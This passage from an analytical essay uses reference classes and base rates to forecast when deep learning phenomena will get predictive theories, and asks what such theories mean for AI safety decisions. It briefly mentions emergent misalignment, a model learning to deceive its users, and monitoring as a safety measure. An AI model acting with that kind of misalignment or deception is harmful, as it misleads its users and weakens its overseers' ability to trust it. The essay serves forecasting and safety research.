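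These bounds are judgements about which errors to allow for, so they don't have the exact coverage of a confidence interval. Someone who suspects that certain behaviours will never have a predictive theory should go below 6%, and someone who expects agents to take over most research within a few years should go above 58%.

### Which class does a puzzle belong to?

All of this depends on treating a new puzzle as a member of some class, but every puzzle belongs to many classes with different rates, so its probability changes with the class chosen. Nothing about the puzzle itself determines which class is right. Philosophers call this the **reference class problem**, which Hájek (2007) discusses in *The reference class problem is your problem too*.

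Suppose researchers discover tomorrow that a language model behaves dangerously after some apparently harmless training. This would be a deep learning phenomenon, a language-model phenomenon and a safety failure. For each of these categories, the table gives the chance of a tested account within a year, calculated with the same constant-rate method.

| Class | Members used | Chance within 1 year |
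|---|---|---|
| Deep learning phenomena | All nine | 47% |
| Behaviours found in language models | In-context learning and emergent misalignment | 58% |
| Safety failures, earlier date for adversarial examples | Adversarial examples and emergent misalignment | 78% |
| Safety failures, later date for adversarial examples | Adversarial examples and emergent misalignment | 27% |

The narrower classes look more relevant, but each has only two members. With the later date, the 95% interval for safety failures runs from 4% to 68%. Repeatedly narrowing the class to fit the new puzzle better eventually leaves only the puzzle itself, which has no recorded waiting time.

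People who forecast large projects have faced this problem and still recommend reference classes. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) draws on work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Dan Lovallo, who distinguish an **inside view**, forecasting a project from its own details, from an **outside view**, starting from how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg says the class should be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable.

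His main illustration is Kahneman's story about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that it would take them 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked to recall similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He could think of no reason why this team would do better, yet his own first estimate had ignored what he knew about the others. The team finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

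The expert's answer also shows why open cases matter. If he had recalled only the teams that finished, he would have confidently forecast seven to ten years. With the other teams included, the estimated chance that his team would finish at all was only about 60%.

Broader evidence than this story comes from Flyvbjerg, who reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. He argues that if the errors came only from poor data or crude models, they would have scattered around zero and shrunk as methods improved. Instead, the forecasts stayed too low, which points to optimism or to planners who understate costs to get their projects approved.

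The case for the outside view is weaker for deep learning than for infrastructure. Flyvbjerg could draw on records of many railways, bridges and roads, but we have only nine dated phenomena here, and some of the dates are disputed. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a reference class as both art and science. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may not predict unprecedented outcomes. An AI system that does its own research could well be unprecedented.

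Even so, the reference class problem is no reason to prefer the inside view. People who judge a puzzle by its details still have to decide which details matter, and they usually do so by remembering earlier puzzles, without listing them or counting the failures. An explicit class at least lets critics see what was left out. When plausible classes give different base rates, an estimate should show the difference, as the wide ranges above do.

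More forecasts would also help. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, although statistical methods still can't solve it for an individual case. Researchers could list 50 current puzzles in deep learning, give each a chance of being explained within five years, and later check whether about half of those given a 50% chance were explained. Unlike a single forecast about emergent misalignment, this would show which kinds of puzzle they had misjudged.

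The outside view also provides a check on the forecast at the end of Simon and colleagues' paper, that a theory of learning can solve ten open questions within a decade. Their forecast is an inside view, from people who know the research well and have devoted their careers to it. If each question had the same chance of being solved as one of the nine phenomena had of getting a predictive theory, about one or two of the ten would be solved in a decade, about three at the doubled rate, and about six at the top of the confidence interval. The result could be better, because they may have chosen unusually tractable questions and a single advance could settle several at once. But solving all ten would far exceed the record so far.

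### Explaining a phenomenon and supporting a safety decision

Someone who has to decide whether an AI system is safe to release often needs more than a tested account of one phenomenon. Before training a model on new data, for example, a developer needs to know whether that data will produce emergent misalignment. This requires a theory whose predictions hold even for a model larger than any researchers have studied.

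Nguyen thinks few theories of deep learning can do this reliably. He contrasts them with the theory of gravity, which covers both falling objects on Earth and the orbit of the Moon. Most regularities in deep learning hold only in settings close to those where researchers found them. Each new generation of AI systems takes developers away from those settings, so safety decisions tend to depend on the theory where researchers have tested it least.

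In the Imbue interview, Simon's co-author Daniel Kunin compares the problem to bridge building. A bridge engineer designs the bridge itself and can calculate when it will fall, but machine learning engineers design a process that produces the model, so it is much harder to know how their choices will affect the model. Learning mechanics is meant to connect those choices to the result. Simon and colleagues also want the theory to have clearly stated limits, which would be as useful to a regulator as its predictions.

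A completed learning mechanics might still leave the main safety questions open. Simon and colleagues say it will be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. It could predict how quickly a model's loss will fall without revealing whether the model has learned to deceive its users. They look to mechanistic interpretability for that. It studies the mechanisms inside trained networks, and they describe it as still largely qualitative. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. A safety decision may need all three, and would then have to wait for the slowest of them.

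How long this takes depends heavily on whether one theory can cover many behaviours. Suppose a decision requires predictive theories of five behaviours. If each behaviour needs its own theory, and each independently has a 14% chance of getting one within ten years, the chance of having all five by then is less than 0.01%. Even with a 58% chance for each, it is only about 7%. If a single theory covered all five, only one success would be needed, so the chance would be the full 14% or 58%. This may be the best argument for pursuing a general theory instead of explaining phenomena one at a time.

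There is no good base rate for a theory of that kind. Simon and colleagues say that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop, but this leaves out fields in which people worked for just as long and never arrived at a mature theory. A historian could try to list those fields, but would first have to decide what counts as a field and when its theory was mature, and those decisions are harder than dating any of the nine phenomena.

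Nguyen separates scientific understanding from reliable operation and observes that modern AI has mostly pursued reliable operation. Developers can make a system safer without a theory of its behaviour by testing it, monitoring it and making the kind of repairs that automated researchers found. These methods provide the most assurance in situations similar to those already tested. If a failure might appear only in a more capable system, or only after release, a developer without a predictive theory has to rely on judgement, limit how people can use the system, or delay it.
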